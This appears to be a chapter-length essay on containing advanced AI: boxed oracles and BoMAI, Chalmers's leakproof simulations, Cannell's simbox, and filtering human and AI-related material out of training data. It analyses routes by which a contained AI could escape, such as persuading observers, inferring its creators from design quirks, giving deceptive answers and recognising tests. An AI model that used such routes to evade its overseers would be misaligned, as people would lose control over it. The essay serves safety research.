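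Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes a world where nobody reads it, although anyone who asks a question intends to read the reply. The obvious alternative is an answer that stays true once people have read it, which for the company above is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But there are often several such answers. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed while her investors look on. An answer of 10% would come true by scaring them off, and an answer of 90% would come true by attracting their money, so an oracle that picks between them would determine how likely the start-up is to succeed.

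His remedy is to have the oracle report the smallest set of values that meets two conditions. The set must contain the value that would occur if the oracle gave no answer, and every value that would occur if readers acted on any part of the set. If investors treated a range of profits as they would its top value, the range for the example company would run from 6 to 10.5. This fixed rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it depends on the oracle's own estimates of how people would react, which a machine with aims of its own could still misreport.

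### A sealed room and a short horizon

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020, let people read every answer. They call their machine BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It is myopic, or short-sighted, because it tries to maximize only the reward in its current episode, a session of limited length:

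1. A human operator goes into a room with the computer, and the door locks.
2. The machine prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 each time.
3. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any exchanges still to come count as zero.
4. The operator leaves, free to act on what the machine wrote. Another episode begins only when an operator returns and starts one.

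The room stops outside events from affecting the reward while the machine can still earn any. It does not contain the machine's influence, because the operator carries the machine's words out. A plan to gain power in the world might succeed, but it would begin only after the machine had collected its last reward for that episode.

Safety then depends on the seal around the machine. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure between the layers rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford this, and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

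The machine has to learn how its world works. In some episodes a human mentor chooses what it prints, more often when the machine expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choices. The share of episodes the mentor controls falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the machine eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to earn far more.

The machine also has to learn that influencing the outside world won't increase its reward, and experience alone may not teach it this. It might hypothesize that its reward is whatever number the operator types, or that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory, which someone outside could later be tricked into changing. If nobody has ever altered the stored number, both hypotheses fit all the evidence. A machine that believed the second would have a reason to influence the outside world.

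Cohen and colleagues therefore make the machine favor hypotheses that need little memory. The initial weight of each hypothesis is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses during an episode and β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, each additional cell cuts the weight by a factor of 100. A hypothesis in which the reward depends on outside events should use more memory than one about the room alone, because it has to compute those events during the episode, while the other can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

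The safety theorem rests on these assumptions:

- **Prior support:** the true environment is among the hypotheses the machine considers. (The result about the machine's intelligence also requires this of the mentor's way of choosing.)
- **Space requirements:** take any sufficiently accurate hypothesis on which the reward depends on outside effects of the machine's actions in the same episode. It uses more memory than a perfectly accurate hypothesis needs.
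- **An intact computer:** nobody has tampered with the machine that runs the algorithm.

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis "benign" if it does not make an episode's reward depend on such outside effects. This is a technical sense, narrower than a lack of any disposition to harm people. If ν̂(i) is the hypothesis that the machine finds most probable at the start of episode i, the theorem is

lim_{β→0} P(∃ i₀ ∀ i > i₀ : ν̂(i) is benign) = 1.

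A severe enough penalty on memory makes it as likely as desired that, from some episode onwards, the machine always plans with a benign hypothesis. This is because the machine's favoured hypothesis eventually becomes accurate and, with a severe penalty, probably ends up using no more memory than the true hypothesis needs. By the space assumption, an accurate hypothesis that is not benign would use more memory, so the favoured one must be benign.

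The theorem does not specify how many episodes must pass before its guarantee holds. For the episodes before then, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the machine will probably learn that opening the door ends the reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to plan anything elaborate there. A revised version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), is no more definite about this period. These early episodes matter because a catastrophe in one of them would prevent any later ones.

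*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum discussion of the design, lists prize-winning comments. The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for pointing out that a short hypothesis might contain simulated aliens who predict accurately. These aliens could have their own goals, and might use the machine's reliance on their predictions to steer it before the theorem's guarantee applies.

The space requirement is the weakest assumption. Prior support requires the machine to consider hypotheses that simulate the entire world, which Cohen and colleagues accept makes the algorithm hopelessly impractical. But a theorist can satisfy it by including every computable hypothesis, provided that the world is computable. There is no similar way to guarantee the space requirement. The evidence for it comes from ten simple simulated tasks, where programs for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks.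 Two walking tasks with environments of the same size used widths of 400 and 1,600, so size was clearly not the only factor. Cohen and colleagues present these data only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

There is also a more basic doubt, because the machine has to model the operator to predict the operator's rewards, and the operator judges a cancer treatment or a business plan by what it would do outside the room. An accurate hypothesis about the room may therefore already contain a model of much of the outside world, so making the reward depend on that world may not always take any more memory.

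Even if every assumption holds, the machine aims to convince the operator, so it has a reason to be right only to the extent that the operator can recognize a right answer. Paul Christiano also won a prize for making this point. A comment in the same discussion, *Can you give some intuitions about why the system uses a human*, suggests sending in an eminent cancer researcher, who would test the machine's proposal outside and return better able to judge the next one. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct deceptive answers by trial and error, because the machine isn't seeking power. That is reasonable if a proposal is worthless, but less so if trying it does serious damage, which could happen without the machine intending any effect outside the room.

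### Training a machine with no stake in the outcome

The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI are safe only if the machine pursues exactly the reward its builders define. Although theorists can stipulate this, builders cannot be sure of it in a machine they train, and that uncertainty was Chalmers's reason for wanting external constraints. A machine that had picked up another goal in training might give up its reward to pursue that goal.

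In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, try to prevent such goals from forming. They contrast this with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence after it was built, and propose to "train the AI within the box". In Chalmers's terms, this replaces external constraints with an internal one.

The Predictor, the central part of a newer Scientist AI design, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, another system rewrites most texts as records of who claimed what. The Predictor then learns from "the author wrote that the drug is safe" and has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. This should discourage it from imitating people, including their goals and deceptions. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people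 read its answers. Before releasing an answer, the system also has the Predictor estimate whether the release would cause specified harms, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

They argue that a Predictor could bring about a complicated harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training gives it no push in that direction. Their bound is

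P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the maximum factor by which training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The argument that the real values are small is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting system must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

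In one proposed response to the problem of self-fulfilling answers, the Predictor forecasts what each possible answer would bring about. Separate code then chooses among the answers that would come true if given, using criteria that people can inspect. Heitzig offers his set-valued rule as a replacement for this choice, so that nobody has to make it.

The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that people build around a Predictor. Yet Bengio and colleagues expect the code around the Predictor to supply agency when a task needs it.

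## Raising the machine in a simulated world

An oracle could choose its answers for their effect on the reader, but according to premise 4, only if it knows something about readers. Premise 5 is that the builders can keep that knowledge from it. One way to try is to raise the machine in a simulation with no people and as few signs of them as possible.

Chalmers arrives at this idea through a series of precautions, each of which turns out to need another:

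1. Create the machine in a virtual world. It can do as it likes there without acting directly on ours, while people study its behaviour and its internal processing in many different environments.
2. Let nothing out. The laws of the virtual world should ensure that no action inside it can cause a leak.
3. People must still observe the machine, which already lets something out.
4. The observers can open the way out, because they will presumably keep some means of connecting the machine to our world.
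5. A machine that understands people can therefore get out by giving them a reason to release it. If it can talk to them, it might mention the patients it could save in the coming days. An AI++ that had only read human texts could work out how to behave so that anyone watching would let it out.
6. The builders must therefore stop information from getting in as well.
7. But they designed its world, and it can draw conclusions about them from the design.

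The last point probably explains why Chalmers changed his advice. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of his talk at the Singularity Summit in New York, lists "no external input" among his rules. His article a year later advises minimizing input instead. The report also records that he thought simulated evolution the most plausible route to AI++. Evolving machines need an environment, so a virtual world suited both his forecast and his concern for safety.

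### Red pills and observers

The builders can write the simulated world's laws without a red pill, a way for an inhabitant to leave, but a bug in the simulation's software might still create one. Players of old console games have found sequences of ordinary moves that rewrite the game's program. Engineers can look for such bugs, and they are more likely to find them in a small, simple program.

Engineers cannot block escape through the observers this way, because it depends on what people decide. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers says that the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed simulations. He imagines superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulated universes running overnight and only gather statistics at the end. Human builders could likewise leave their worlds unobserved and read a single score from each, so an inhabitant would have very little means of influencing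 them. But a score is poor evidence that a particular machine is safe to release, so the builders would want to look more closely first.

### Three things to hide

Builders who want to keep a machine from learning about them might hide three things from it: that they exist, what they are like, and that its world is artificial. The machine could discover any one of these without the other two.

If the machine finds a serial number on its body, it concludes that somebody built it and may still be around. But it believes the valley is a natural place where its builders left it, and it can learn almost nothing about their character from the serial number.

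Now suppose there is no serial number, but a careless programmer has left a shelf of human novels in a hut. The machine assumes that an extinct people of the valley wrote them. It learns how humans respond to flattery, grief and promises, but does not suspect that it has creators or that the valley is artificial.

In a third version there are no novels either, but the machine notices that every sixty-fourth tree has exactly the same bark pattern and concludes that the valley is artificial. It cannot tell whether the makers are still alive or whether some automatic process produced the valley, and it knows almost nothing about what the makers might be like.

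The novels are the most useful of these discoveries for persuading people. The serial number gives the machine someone to address and the bark gives it a reason to look for a world outside, but the machine wouldn't learn what to say from either. If it had read the novels and then found the serial number, it might guess that its builders resembled the characters, and it could use what it had read to persuade them.

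Chalmers thinks that an AI++ might not need evidence of creators, because it could devise ways to escape based only on the possibility that they exist. For example, it might reason that anyone who builds a world wants something from it, and then try to be useful. Concealing the creators' existence is therefore a weak defence, and premise 5 depends mainly on concealing what they are like.

### Unintelligent design

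Chalmers would remove both quirks of design and any hint that there was a designer. In a footnote he jokes that the inhabitants might have an "unintelligent design" movement. Its members would look for evidence of design that reveals the creators' weaknesses, much as supporters of intelligent design in our world look for evidence of an intelligent creator. He expects that actual theology has something similar and mentions a fictional variant in Robert Sawyer's novel *Calculating God*.

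Such a movement could find evidence in how its world is rendered. Computer graphics usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. An inhabitant who discovered that every colour in its world was a mixture of three might guess something about its makers' eyes. If distant hills gained detail only when somebody approached them, it might guess that its makers were short of computing power.

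The builders can remove a quirk only if they notice it, and they are least likely to notice the assumptions that all humans share. But knowing the number of receptors in an eye is a long way from knowing what would make its owner feel pity. Chalmers does not estimate how much a superintelligence could infer about human feelings from such details.

### Two ways to build the world

The computer that runs a virtual world limits the speed and capacity of the world's inhabitants. Any further drawbacks depend on how the builders produce the inhabitants' minds.

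In the first of the two designs Chalmers considers, everything in the simulated world, including the machine's brain, follows the same physics. An inhabitant that opened a skull would find the organ that does the thinking, and could study and improve it. But simulating a brain atom by atom would take an enormous amount of computation. A human brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time. Even at one operation per atom per step, running a brain at normal speed would take about 10⁴¹ operations a second.

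The second design simulates a simple physics and runs the inhabitants' minds in separate programs, as most video games do. This takes far less computation, but the inhabitants would not find their brains anywhere in their bodies or surroundings. Chalmers expects them to adopt some form of Cartesian dualism, Descartes's view that the mind is a different kind of thing from the body. They would be right, because their minds run outside their world's physics.

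Leaving brains out of the simulation saves computation, but it also gives the inhabitants a major clue that their world is artificial. An inhabitant might notice that a blow to the head never affects anyone's thoughts, and wonder where the thinking happens. It might still not conclude that it lives in a computer, since many humans have believed in immaterial souls without concluding that.

The second design also makes it harder for the inhabitants to improve themselves, because they cannot access their own mental processes. They could build computers inside their world and design AI on those, but this would bring back the limits of the first design. Otherwise the simulation's builders would have to give them a special way to monitor and reprogram their own minds, and an inhabitant might well ask who had provided it. Chalmers thinks slow progress may not be a bad thing, because people could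 examine early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

### Cannell's simbox

The most detailed plan for such a world is Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong. A simbox is a simulation sandbox, a closed virtual world for testing AI designs. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", where empowerment means roughly the ability to achieve whatever goals one turns out to have. Cannell wants to find designs for minds that first seek empowerment for themselves, as he thinks children do, and later seek it for others as they grow up.

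His worlds are of the kind that needs less computation, with minds computed separately and scenery computed only where somebody is looking. He guesses that about 10¹⁶ operations a second could do the work of a brain, 10²⁵ times fewer than the atom-by-atom figure. Most of the computation goes to the minds, so he estimates that simboxing need add little more than one final training run outside the simulation.

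The inhabitants live in low-tech historical or fantasy settings and have no words for "computation" or "simulation". Their senses suit their own world, so a creature raised in a cartoon would have no reason to believe that our world is real. Cannell argues that knowledge, more than talent, makes a mind dangerous. If Einstein had been raised in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become a philosopher like Plato, but more likely a farmer. Peter McCluskey's *Blog post review* (2022) summarizes the aim as giving the inhabitants little chance of detecting the simulation and little evidence about the world that runs it.

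Magic takes the place of technology, and spells can stand in for nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. Mastering magic is a hard intellectual puzzle, and the inhabitants have reason to solve it because it brings power. In the final test, one inhabitant has enough magic to control the world and must either die to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or rule for ever by sacrificing everyone else. Panels of human judges score the inhabitants' behaviour and can read their thoughts. The inhabitants never learn their scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges. Cannell also suggests copying the other inhabitants out of several finished worlds and asking which world they would prefer to live in again.

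Cannell worries more about religion than about inhabitants hacking their way out. An inhabitant who expects a god to reward good deeds after death has a selfish reason to be good, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of altruism. Such a religion would also be roughly correct, since unseen beings really are judging the inhabitants and may bring them back to life. Human societies have often arrived at such beliefs, and Cannell remarks that if our own world is a simbox, it seems poorly designed. He would write belief systems for the inhabitants with no divine judgement, or with judgement based on something irrelevant to altruism, such as the Aztec belief in a paradise reserved for people who died by drowning or lightning.

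Cannell's plan hides that the creators exist and that the world is artificial, but it does much less to hide what the creators are like. His inhabitants have humanlike bodies and minds and live in societies, so an inhabitant who learns to win over its neighbours has learned much of what it would need to win over its judges. Human writers design the worlds, and people may enter them as characters to guide the inhabitants' early training. In the simplest version, a language model describes the world in a text adventure, so every sentence the inhabitants read comes from a program that learned to write from humans, and a builder would find it much harder to remove the human outlook from that text than to remove the word "computer".

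Cannell also sees little risk in letting the public watch the simulations like television. Chalmers's point about observers suggests more caution, because viewers may grow fond of an inhabitant and demand its release even if it doesn't know they exist.

### What commenters objected

Cannell would test designs more than individual minds. Once a design passed, its builders would train it again in our world, with our knowledge. Several objections in the discussions that followed concern this retraining. The same starting program might produce a kind mind in the sandbox and a dangerous one outside, because the two would learn from different experiences.

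In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes argues that humans have no innate drive for empowerment as such, because infants could not work out which actions lead to it. They have simpler drives that approximate it, such as a fear of heights, and such approximations tend to fail in new environments. Byrnes is writing about people, but a machine's concern for others might also be an approximation, one that works in a simulated world of wizards but fails in a real world of factories and stock markets.

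Cannell hopes that many runs, in simulated worlds of varying complexity, will reveal trends that let people predict how a design will behave outside the simulation. Engineers use other tests this way, and the approach might work for gradual changes. It is less convincing for the most important change, the jump from a medieval village to the Internet.

A more realistic world would narrow the gap, but its inhabitants would learn more about our world. It would also take more computing power, and some readers doubted that anyone would pay for enough. The simulation may have to run many inhabitants through whole childhoods. In response, Cannell proposes letting copies of one mind live in different worlds and pool what they learn. A hundred copies in a hundred worlds could learn almost a hundred times as fast, though he concedes that this is unrealistic.

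### Hopeless for a superintelligence, useful before then

Chalmers concludes that a leakproof world is an unattainable ideal. If an AI++ wants to escape, he writes, it "almost certainly will". For early AI and AI+, he thinks we can reasonably expect at least an initial period in which we can observe them without giving them control over our world.

Chalmers concludes that an AI++ would almost certainly escape, but his argument shows only that it could. He writes that it "might" use inferences from the design to find an exit, "might well" find hints that its builders missed, and "might" manage without any hints. Escape is more likely if the machine has years to try and needs to succeed only once, and if its builders cannot tell which of its actions are attempts. But if its world contains no novels, the machine also has to use scraps of evidence like repeated bark to work out what influences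 its observers. Chalmers shows that some information must get in, but leaves open whether it would be enough for the machine to escape.

The claim about early systems is more modest and better supported, because a machine only somewhat cleverer than people should learn less from the same traces. But it depends on the machine staying at that level. Chalmers relies partly on the host computer to limit growth. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Blog post review* doubted a similar assumption, since an AI that programs much better than humans may fit far more intelligence into the same hardware. One of them preferred to limit a model's capabilities and rate of learning deliberately. Chalmers suggests that people might decide what to do with the systems when they start to design others as intelligent as themselves. That would be a reasonable point to choose, provided the observers recognised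 the design work.

He also says that a virtual world is almost certainly safer than building AI in physically embodied form. That is a fair comparison with a robot, but most AI systems today run in data centres and learn from text, with neither a robot body nor a simulated upbringing.

### Machines that have already read about us

A model trained on human text from the start encounters all three facts before it enters a simulated world. It has read that people create AI systems and what people are like, and it has probably read about simulated worlds, perhaps including Chalmers's. A simulation can still keep the model's mistakes away from real equipment, which helps with premise 2 but not premise 5. The model may also recognise the simulation as a test.

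Cannell accepts this, and says people should not try to simbox a moderately superhuman machine that had digested much of the Internet, because it might be hard to contain and its awareness of the simulation could spoil the tests. He would withhold humanity's written knowledge from any untested design. In 2022 he also thought transformers, the networks behind language models, were unlikely to reach human-level AI in their existing form. If he had been right, developers might have needed another way to raise a mind, and a simulated world would have been a natural candidate. Instead, the leading developers have kept building on human text.

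One commenter predicted that developers would train their systems on enormous collections of mostly post-1000 BC text, whatever Cannell advised. A developer could still test a new design in a simbox before giving it the text. The developer would then be releasing a mind that had read millions of human books after testing one that had never heard of humans.

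## Training a machine without information about people

Developers could keep human novels away from a machine without the expense of raising it in a simulated world. They choose the data that most AI systems learn from, so they could leave the machine in our world and take the human material out of its training data. The machine could then work on real problems from the start, without having to move from a simulated medieval village to the Internet. It would probably realise that somebody had built it, but it would have little from which to form a human model, and premise 5 depends mainly on that.

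### Reasons to avoid human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar, of DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged other safety researchers to look for designs of this kind. Most practical work at the time instead had machines learn what people want from their statements, choices or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that such data show how people judge things, often with little time or information. These judgements can differ from what people would want on reflection.

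Suppose a city asks a machine to design its mass transit system. The engineers first test it with data on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with good arguments. If the machine knows nothing about people, it cannot have tailored its designs to impress them, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it has a model of people, it may have found a design that only looks good, which may be easier to find than one that is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a machine with such a model to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, and whose high mark is therefore weaker evidence of what she knows.

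Some invented numbers give an idea of the difference. Suppose half of the machine's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

If the machine has information about what the engineers overlook, and its bad designs pass inspection as often as its good ones, then passing leaves the probability that a design is good at 0.5.

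Even a machine with no human model can end up fooling its engineers. Each time they notice a flaw, they change the machine and try again, and over many rounds they may settle on a version whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure toward hidden flaws weaker than the pressure in a machine with a human model, because it acts only when people inspect a result, while a machine with a human model can test every idea against that model. Chalmers wanted information containment to stop the machine from persuading people. Their argument gives builders a second reason, which he did not stress, because the machine's ignorance would also make people's checks more reliable.

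Programming errors are another reason to train a machine without information about people. Getting a plus or minus sign wrong in a machine that pursues human welfare could make it pursue human misery, while the same mistake in a machine that solves puzzles would leave the puzzles unsolved. Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system with an accurate model of people needs only a small change to manipulate them, since it can use the same predictions to do so. And if a machine acts on human values, outsiders can influence it by threatening what people value.

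Their remaining reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts beings with goals might develop parts with goals of their own. They think human models add only a little to the second risk.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models has drawbacks. It is not obvious how a machine that proves theorems or assembles things atom by atom would lead to a good future. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them, and a transit system has to serve human passengers. People who try to write down exactly what they want usually leave something out, which is why researchers would like machines to infer it. For some jobs, imitating human thought may work best. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that builders should either model humans very well or not at all, and should probably decide early.

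Rohin Shah of DeepMind later debated the question with Garrabrant in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). According to Shah, the main counterargument is that people could make a machine much safer by overseeing how it thinks. A machine under such oversight would probably learn about its overseers to satisfy them, so builders who want to keep it ignorant of people may have to give up the oversight.

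### Science and mathematics only

In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a training plan along these lines, which he called STEM AI. Its builders would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which examine the inside of a neural network, to check that the system was not modeling anything else.

Hubinger did not expect the training to give the system good aims. He thought that the most capable systems of this kind would probably still come into conflict with people, because resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. He hoped instead that the system would never start pursuing such a goal in the outside world. Without human models it would be less able to trick people, and perhaps less likely to become an agent, since modelling agents may encourage a system to act like one. However,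 a system that thinks only about its assigned problems might solve them by creating another system, whose thinking might not be restricted.

He also saw a strategic danger in STEM AI. It could produce powerful technology and make advanced AI easier to build, but it could not help make the next AI serve people, because that requires thinking about people. Hubinger suggested that it might work on whole-brain emulation instead, which would lead towards the human-based AI of Chalmers's first maxim. However, this work would require it to learn a good deal about human brains.

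Machines can reach superhuman skill without human examples in at least some fields. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. Games are an easy case because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics is nearly as easy because a program can check a proof. But much of what people know about chemistry or materials is in articles that humans wrote for other humans.

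Even if the plan works, the result may not be a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It might surpass everyone at physics but be unable to follow a conversation or draft a contract. STEM AI would then show that people can safely have some of the benefits of superintelligence, which is a weaker conclusion than the one the six premises are meant to support.

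### A superintelligent learner that knows almost nothing

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) offered a way around this problem of definition five years before Hubinger wrote. Eric Drexler, whose faith in rules and physical barriers Vinge had criticised in 1993, distinguishes the ability to learn from what a system has learned. People call infants intelligent, though they know very little, because they can learn almost anything. A machine could be superintelligent in the same sense while knowing nothing about humans.

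MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest adequate description of something. Drexler assumes that developers have an AI that can improve AI systems but whose contents they cannot read. His plan has these steps:

1. The developers ask the AI to rewrite itself as the smallest program that can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught.
2. They teach copies of this small learner one specialty each, from material that they have checked. Drexler calls this "knowledge metering".
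3. They can compress each specialist again, to remove whatever its job does not require, including the ability to learn more.
4. They start every task from the same saved state, so that a specialist does not accumulate information from the questions people ask it.
5. They combine several specialists when a job needs more than one.

The first step removes facts because they take up space and are easy to teach again later. For example, a learner needs some general readiness for language, but it does not need a vocabulary, and it could not guess whether that vocabulary should be Chinese or English. Drexler argues that most of biology also cannot be guessed from first principles, and presumably neither can much of human psychology. A specific plan for acting in the world also consists largely of such facts, so compression should remove any plans the original AI had, even if nobody understood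 them.

Drexler gives the example of an engineering system that discusses its designs with its users. One specialist talks and sketches with the user, and another turns the conversation into a physical specification. The specialists that invent and test designs receive only the specification, so they need no knowledge of people. The specialist that talks to the user does no engineering, but it has a model of humans and chooses every word the user reads, so builders would have good reason to make it much less capable than the others.

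Drexler admits that these techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because safe specialists could together form a dangerous system. The plan also depends on an untrusted AI doing the compression honestly, so he would, if necessary, return to an early version that is not yet dangerous and develop it again along a different path. When a specialist learns ordinary facts about the world, people may also find it "extraordinarily hard to judge" what else it could infer from them.

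In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose limiting how much a machine knows instead of choosing what it knows. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, since a compressed English Wikipedia takes up about 12 gigabytes, and mention 10 megabytes as a possible limit. Ten megabytes could still hold a dozen novels, so limiting quantity is a poor substitute for choosing the content.

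Drexler wrote in 2015 that machine learning already separated learning from knowledge, because a short program learned from a large set of data. An untrained network still has no knowledge. But today's language models get much of their general ability from the same human text that they use to learn about people. Builders who want a capable learner that doesn't know about people would have to find another source of ability or remove the information about people from the text.

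### What filtering has achieved

Researchers have so far removed only subjects much smaller than humanity from training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed only hazardous biology, but it is still the best evidence on whether a language model can stay ignorant of something its developers left out.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones. The filtering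 used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about biology relevant to weapons. Ignorance was hard to measure because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so they set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version in which they rated each answer separately. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

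The filtered models' ignorance also lasted through further training, known as fine-tuning. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo the safeguards that developers add to a finished model, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back. A filtered model has to learn the subject, while one trained to keep quiet about it already contains the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that collecting suitable text might be the harder part.

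But the filtered models could still understand and use the missing facts when they saw them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, draws the same lesson for models that can search the Internet. If a machine were trained without human data, any question from a user could supply some of the missing information. Drexler's fresh start for each task would stop the machine from keeping that information, but not from using it during the task.

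O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods, by adding documents in which another AI had altered the biology. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Similarly, a machine given a false account of what people fear would still learn that people have fears.

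In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. The model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, and its useful abilities remained intact.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens, so a document could lose a medical phrase and keep the rest. The largest model scored near chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, and about the same on other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of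 the computation. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering much larger models.

Outsiders know little about what the big companies leave out of their training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the companies have the resources for this kind of filtering but are "incredibly secretive". OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model it released for anyone to download.

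### Why people are harder to leave out than pathogens

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has worked less well on general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on knowing any particular fact. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

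Most documents reveal something about human psychology. A recipe shows what people enjoy, a contract shows what they fear others will do, and a chemistry textbook may tell its readers not to be discouraged. Removing all such documents might leave the builders with only formal proofs, measurements, gene sequences and computer code without its comments. Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents could save more, for example by removing only the encouragement from the chemistry textbook.

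Even a few missed fragments of information about people might matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short quotations in its training documents, although its developers had selected documents in English. A machine might similarly form a rough idea of human feelings from small fragments, although understanding people well enough to steer them is much harder than producing some French.

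Political censorship is the closest thing to filtering facts about people on a large scale. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety methods, describes Chinese AI companies that remove "problematic" information from their data. It adds that filtering public text can affect models made elsewhere, and that Western models censor themselves when people write to them in Simplified Chinese. The Chinese companies want models that avoid certain subjects, not models that lack an understanding of people, so the practice is no evidence that information containment would work. It does show that whoever removes facts about people also decides what the machine's users won't learn from it.

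### Adding and removing text about AI

Text about AI is especially relevant to containment because a machine can learn from it how people expect AI to behave and what they fear from it. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model might behave badly partly because it was trained on so many stories and papers about AI behaving badly.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary text. For another, they removed about 9% of the data, consisting of most discussion of AI along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems acting badly in difficult situations for one model and acting well for the other.

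Each model then acted as an AI assistant in thousands of short scenarios, choosing between a good and a bad action in each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. Some questions came from articles, and the invented documents covered the same scenarios. Others came from textbooks, and no documents had been written for them. The table gives the share of bad choices before any further training.

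| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out text helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even when the model was also trained on everything the filter would have removed. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model did less well because its training data contained almost no examples of an AI making a serious decision. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it.

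The advantage remained after all four models were further trained to act as helpful assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The added text lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Oddly, after the further training, the model trained on bad examples also chose better than the ordinary one. The models are small, and a two-option question tests what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which does not establish what a capable machine would do with real power.

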